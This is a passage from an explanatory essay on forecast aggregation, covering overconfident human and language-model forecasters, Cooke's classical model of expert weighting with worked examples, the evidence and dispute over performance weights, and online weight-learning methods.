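Unequal skill and correlation can explain these results. If two rankings have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and c with each other, the correlation of their average with the outcome is roughly

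(r₁ + r₂)/√(2 + 2c)

When c is 0, the average beats the better ranking only if the worse one is more than 41% as good, the same threshold as for Bahrami's pairs. When c is higher, the two rankings have to be closer in quality. The correlations between the investors and the top models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58. At 0.58, the worse ranking has to be at least 78% as good, but the best investor's was only 61% as good as Gemini's. With these values, the formula gives 0.67 for the combination, which matches the reported result. GPT-5 Mini was 96% as good as Gemini, so averaging the two could help even if their rankings were very similar.

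Equal weights are therefore a poor choice when one forecaster is known to be much better than the rest. But the comparison with Gemini is a hard test of equal weights, because users would have had to know in advance that Gemini would do best. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, and Gemini was again among the strongest models. However, the accuracy rankings of the 19 models in both tests had a correlation of only about 0.54, so a user who picked a model based on the first test could easily have missed the best one in the second.

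## Overconfident forecasters, and weights earned by testing

In the earlier example of precision weighting, two forecasters had independent errors with standard deviations of 1°C and 2°C, and the less accurate one deserved 20% of the weight. Suppose this forecaster claims a standard deviation of only 0.5°C. Weighting by stated precision then raises their share to 80%, and the variance of the combined error becomes

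0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 4 = 2.6

This is worse than equal weights (1.25) or the better forecaster alone (1). The combined forecast also looks far more reliable than it is. The claimed precisions of 1 and 4 add to 5, which implies a variance of 0.2. 90% intervals based on that variance would contain the outcome only 35% of the time.

If the better forecaster predicts 0°C and the overconfident one 3°C, the town gets a combined forecast of 2.4°C with almost no chance of frost, so it doesn't salt its roads. The correct weights would give 0.6°C and a 25% chance of frost. As in the earlier example of two forecasts 3°C apart, the town should have suspected from the gap that at least one forecaster had overstated their precision.

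If the less accurate forecaster exaggerated less and claimed a standard deviation of 1.3°C, the combined forecast would still be slightly better than the better forecaster's alone. The weights also stay correct if everyone exaggerates by the same factor. If both forecasters claim half their true standard deviation, the combined variance is 0.8, the lowest possible, although the stated variance is again 0.2.

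### How common overconfidence is

People's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time, according to *Overconfidence in probability distributions* by Soll, Palley and colleagues. If errors follow a bell curve, a forecaster with that 50% hit rate has a true standard deviation 2.4 times the one they state. Precision weighting then gives them about six times the weight they should have relative to a calibrated forecaster.

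Experts are also overconfident in their own fields. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts. The true values fell far too often in the lowest and highest percentiles of the experts' distributions, which suggests that many distributions were too narrow.

Campbell and Moore studied 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 for the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The Irish Times' *professional forecasters cant forecast* (2024) reports that the forecasters had 53% confidence in their forecasts but were correct only 23% of the time. Even when they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time. But Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the same survey's forecasters stated uncertainty that matched the size of their errors for forecasts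 up to a year ahead, though not for longer ones.

Forecasters in a geopolitical tournament did much better. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts from three years of the Good Judgment Project. On average, people were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. These forecasters had to give a probability to every possible outcome and regularly saw their Brier scores. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points. An hour of training reduced this to 2.0 points, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 0.7.

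But even in this group, claims of certainty were unreliable. About 8% of forecasts gave an outcome a probability of 100%, and only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. People's ratings of their own expertise were only weakly related to their accuracy or calibration, so they would have been a poor basis for weights.

Language models also give intervals that are much too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models to estimate unfamiliar quantities, and the models' 99% intervals contained the true value 65% of the time on average. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. More reasoning did not significantly improve coverage. In both studies, adjusting the intervals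 with conformal prediction brought coverage close to the stated level.

Models can be overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found them overconfident on logical reasoning and on detecting hallucinations. On the easiest level of another task, however, their stated confidence was 80.5% when the actual probability of being right was 92.0%. Their confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the task, so a correction learned on hard questions could make their forecasts on easy ones worse.

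Forecasters often have a reason to sound sure. In the alpaca experiments, people put the most trust in forecasts with high stated confidence, and Moore and colleagues cite evidence that the most confident members of a group can have the most influence. Precision weighting adds to this incentive by giving more weight to forecasters who claim more precision. It can be hard to tell whether forecasters are exaggerating strategically or are sincerely overconfident. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds that professional forecasters revise their economic forecasts too much, which is consistent with either explanation.

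### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing experts and weighting them by their results. Researchers have since used this method, the classical model, for questions about nuclear safety, volcanoes, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* describes the steps:

1. Ask each expert for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the quantities of interest. Ask for the same percentiles on about ten test questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.
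2. Give each expert a calibration score based on where the true answers to the test questions fell.
3. Give each expert an information score based on how narrow their distributions were.
4. Multiply the two scores to get a weight, and set it to zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.
5. Combine the experts' distributions for the quantities of interest in a linear pool with these weights.

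The three percentiles divide the possible values into four ranges. For a calibrated expert, the true values fall in these ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Write p for these probabilities, s for the shares of the N true values that did fall in each range, and ln for the natural logarithm. The mismatch is

2N Σ s ln(s/p)

This measure of mismatch is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score is the chance that a calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck. The analyst looks it up in a standard table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scores near 1 are good, and scores near 0 mean that bad luck is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

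The information score compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over an interval that includes all the experts' answers. If p is the probability the expert gives to each of the four ranges, and r is the share of the interval that the range covers, the score is Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over the questions. Halving the width of a 90% interval roughly doubles the score.

Suppose three experts answer ten test questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the interval for every question is 100 units long, and that each expert always gives a 90% interval of the same width in the middle of it. For expert A, one true value falls below the 5th percentile, four on each side of the median, and one above the 95th percentile. The mismatch is

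20 × [0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89

which gives a calibration score of 0.83. A's 90% intervals are 40 units wide, so the outer ranges each take up 30% of the interval and the inner ones 20%. The information score is 0.1 ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.2) = 0.55. The table gives the results for all three experts, with the misses of B and C also split evenly between high and low:

| Expert | Width of 90% intervals | True values inside | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight | Weight by stated precision |
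|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 80% | 5% |
| B | 20 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% | 19% |
| C | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% | 76% |

Precision weighting would have given C, the most overconfident expert, three-quarters of the weight.

The example assumes a cut-off between 0.002 and 0.10, which excludes only C. In practice, the analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions. This can give one expert all the weight, as it did in at least 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*.

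The calibration score affects an expert's weight much more than the information score does. Within a panel, the best expert's calibration score is usually at least 10,000 times the worst expert's, while information scores differ far less. An expert who narrows their intervals to look informative will therefore usually get less weight. B's intervals are half as wide as A's, which doubles the information score but divides the calibration score by eight.

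Many experts do badly on these tests. Of 530 experts in 49 studies, only 140 had a calibration score above 5%, the usual threshold in statistical tests. But most of the panels included at least one expert who scored above 5%.

### Evidence from 49 panels

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) used those 49 studies, which included 580 test questions in total, to ask whether stated uncertainty improves point forecasts. They compared the simplest combined forecast, the average of the experts' medians, with the median of an equally weighted linear pool and the median of a performance-weighted pool.

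They report that the equally weighted pool improved on the average of the medians by 46%, and the performance-weighted pool by 65%, meaning that the average of the medians typically had errors 1.46 times as large as the first pool's and 1.65 times as large as the second's. Pooling distributions with equal weights thus reduced the typical error by about 32%, and with performance weights by 39%. Most of the improvement came from pooling distributions, which doesn't require any test questions.

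One question shows why pooling helped. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both pools were close to 200. A few very high answers can raise an average a lot but have little effect on a pool's median. Taking the median of the experts' medians would also limit the effect of extreme answers, but the study doesn't include this comparison.

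Performance weights make sense only if some experts are reliably better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had answers from many real ones. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the real panel's average calibration score would be above the shuffled panels' median in about half of the studies. It was above the median in 42 of the 49. They estimate that differences between experts could still be due to luck in about a fifth of the panels.

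Testing weights on the same questions used to calculate them overstates how well they perform. Colson and Cooke therefore calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined distribution on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues updated the analysis. The advantage came from narrower distributions, which gave performance weights a much higher information score, although their average calibration score was lower (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights).

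The gains were largest in panels with one outstanding expert, and some panels did not gain at all. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights, no matter how many questions the researchers used to calculate them.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that experts in the same panel tended to have medians that were too high or too low on the same questions, but differed more in whether their 90% intervals contained the answer. So weighting can favour the experts whose intervals are better calibrated, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares.

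### When averaging more point forecasts makes things worse

Cooke (2025) also examined 40 panels of at least ten experts each (698 experts in total) and measured each error as a proportion of the true value. When Cooke averaged the experts' medians, the mean error was about 23,000 times the true value, hardly better than picking an expert at random. Using only the best-calibrated expert in each panel reduced the mean error to 6.3 times the true value. In the earlier set of 49 panels, the mean error was 1,472 times the true value for the average of the medians, 3.8 times for the median of the equally weighted pool and 2.2 times with performance weights.

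A few enormous errors dominate these means. Cooke attributes this to the fat tails of point forecast errors, where very large errors are much more common than a bell curve would allow. For example, if you draw a number at random between 0 and 1 and divide 1 by it, the result has a one in ten chance of being above 10 and a one in a million chance of being above a million. If you keep drawing, the average of the results never settles on a value, because sooner or later one result is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

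Averaging more experts' answers can make the typical result worse, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who is wildly wrong. Suppose one expert in 50 gives an answer 1,000 times too high and everyone else is exactly right. A panel of five has only a 10% chance of including such an expert, so its average is usually correct. A panel of 50 has a 64% chance, and one such answer makes its average about 21 times too high. In a linear pool of 50 experts, the same person accounts for only 2% of the probability and hardly moves the median.

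*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) concludes that analysts should ask experts for probability distributions and pool those, and should never combine point forecasts. With pooled distributions, adding more experts, and more diverse ones, improves the panel's calibration.

The evidence that larger panels do worse with point forecasts is weaker than the evidence for pooling distributions. The correlation between panel size and error was small, and the panels answered different questions, so the larger panels may have had harder ones. The percentage error measure also exaggerates errors on quantities close to zero. It treats high and low errors differently too, because a forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but can be more than 100% too high.

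The finding also doesn't apply to every kind of forecast. The US survey shows that averaging economists' inflation forecasts reduces their errors, probably because nobody in the survey is wrong by a factor of 1,000. The danger is greatest for unfamiliar quantities that could plausibly be ten or a hundred times larger or smaller than expected.

### The dispute over performance weights

In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe a heated debate about whether these weights are worth using. Critics argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure.

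With ten test questions, luck strongly affects the weights. A perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts have equally narrow distributions, there is a 50% chance that one gets at least twice the other's weight, and a 10% chance that one gets at least ten times as much. Cooke replies that most real experts differ by far more than this. Nane and Cooke accept that the score can detect only large differences with so few questions, but say that such differences are usually present.

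Even so, the weights can change completely when the test questions change. For a 2018 study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 of its 16 test questions. Eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one set, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests can support the method in general, but not the particular weights used in a study.

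Cooke invented the classical model and has co-written much of the research that supports it. Colson and Cooke describe less favourable results from other researchers. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but none in a later analysis of 40 studies.

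These researchers removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the forecast for the missing question. Colson and Cooke argue that this method is biased against performance weights. Suppose two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. Both experts did equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the expert who said 80% appear four times as good, which raises the combined forecast for heads to 68% and leaves only a 32% chance for the missing tail. Leaving out a result always favours the expert who was worse at predicting it. The example supports their point, but it also shows how much a single question can change the weights.

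Colson and Cooke's own test has a different weakness. In a study with ten test questions, each split leaves only two for scoring, too few to penalise overconfidence properly. Suppose a forecaster halves the width of calibrated 90% intervals. If errors follow a bell curve, the intervals will then contain only 59% of outcomes. On two questions, the average calibration score falls from 0.56 to 0.32, but the information score roughly doubles, so their product rises. Colson and Cooke argue that small test sets affect both methods equally, but a lenient test favours whichever method gives narrower distributions. Some of the measured advantage of performance weights may therefore come from overconfidence.

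It is even harder to check whether the test questions resemble the main questions. An expert may know a field's published statistics well but judge poorly how fast an ice sheet will melt. The shuffling test shows that skill carries over from one test question to another, but we may not learn the answers to the main questions for decades. Cooke and colleagues recommend describing each main question as an imaginary measurement, then looking for similar measurements that already exist. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, choosing the test questions took longer than writing them.

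The classical model also gives little weight to experts whose miscalibration could be corrected. Nane and Cooke compare two experts who each forecast rain on 1,000 days, stating 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% on 100 days each. One expert is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it rains on 1% of the days with forecasts below 50% and on 99% of the days with forecasts above 50%. The second expert has a much better Brier score (0.18 against 0.34 on Brier's doubled scale). Nane and Cooke consider this a fault in the score, because the second expert's stated probabilities are so inaccurate. But anyone with the record could read those forecasts as 1% and 99%, and so predict rain almost perfectly.

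The same remedy can also work for the overconfident forecaster at the start of this section. The town could compare ten past errors with the claimed standard deviation of 0.5°C and find that they were typically about four times as large. With only ten errors, its estimate of the true standard deviation would typically be off by about 22%, but using that estimate would reduce the combined variance from 2.6 to between 0.82 and 0.84, close to the minimum of 0.8. This requires the forecaster to overstate its confidence by about the same factor every time. If the factor varies from question to question, the town may do better to give the forecaster less weight.

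### Learning weights as outcomes arrive

When outcomes arrive quickly, users can adjust the weights after each one instead of relying on a single test. V'yugin and Trunov (2021), in *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, propose a method that also uses a confidence level for each forecast, from 0 to 1. The user multiplies each expert's current weight by the confidence level, rescales the results so that they add up to 100%, and combines the distributions. Once the outcome is known, the user multiplies each expert's weight by

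e^(−η × loss)

where η controls how fast the weights change. For an expert with a confidence level of 1, the loss is the continuous ranked probability score of their forecast. At a confidence level of 0, it is the score of the combined forecast, and in between it is a weighted average of the two. So experts who stay out of an unfamiliar situation don't suffer for it, and experts who claim full confidence bear the full cost of their errors.

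Suppose the town uses this method with the two forecasters from the opening example. Each has a confidence level of 1 and starts with half the weight. The better forecaster's average score is 0.56°C, and the overconfident one's is 1.36°C. If temperatures can vary over a 40°C range, the method sets η to 2/40, or 0.05. The overconfident forecaster's weight then typically falls to 12% after 50 nights and 2% after 100, without the town having to work out that the claimed 0.5°C was false.

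The method has a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the weather or the forecasters. If all N experts have a confidence level of 1, the combined forecast's total score exceeds the best expert's by at most half the range times ln N. For the town, this is 20 × ln 2, or about 14°C over a year, or 0.04°C per night. At other confidence levels, the guarantee counts each night in proportion to the expert's confidence.

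V'yugin and Trunov tested the method on hourly electricity demand, using 21 statistical models as experts. One model covered the whole year, four each covered a season, and 16 each covered one part of the day in one season. The researchers assigned each model full confidence in its own period and reduced that confidence gradually to zero outside it. Over a test period of about a year, the combined forecast did better than the whole-year model, the only one that performed reasonably well in all conditions. Because the researchers set the confidence levels themselves, the test doesn't show how well the method works when people exaggerate their confidence.

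The guarantee is also relative only to the best single expert, and a good combination can do better than that expert. Even if the less accurate of the town's two forecasters honestly stated a standard deviation of 2°C, this method would reduce their weight towards zero over time, although the best weighted average of the two point forecasts gives them 20%.
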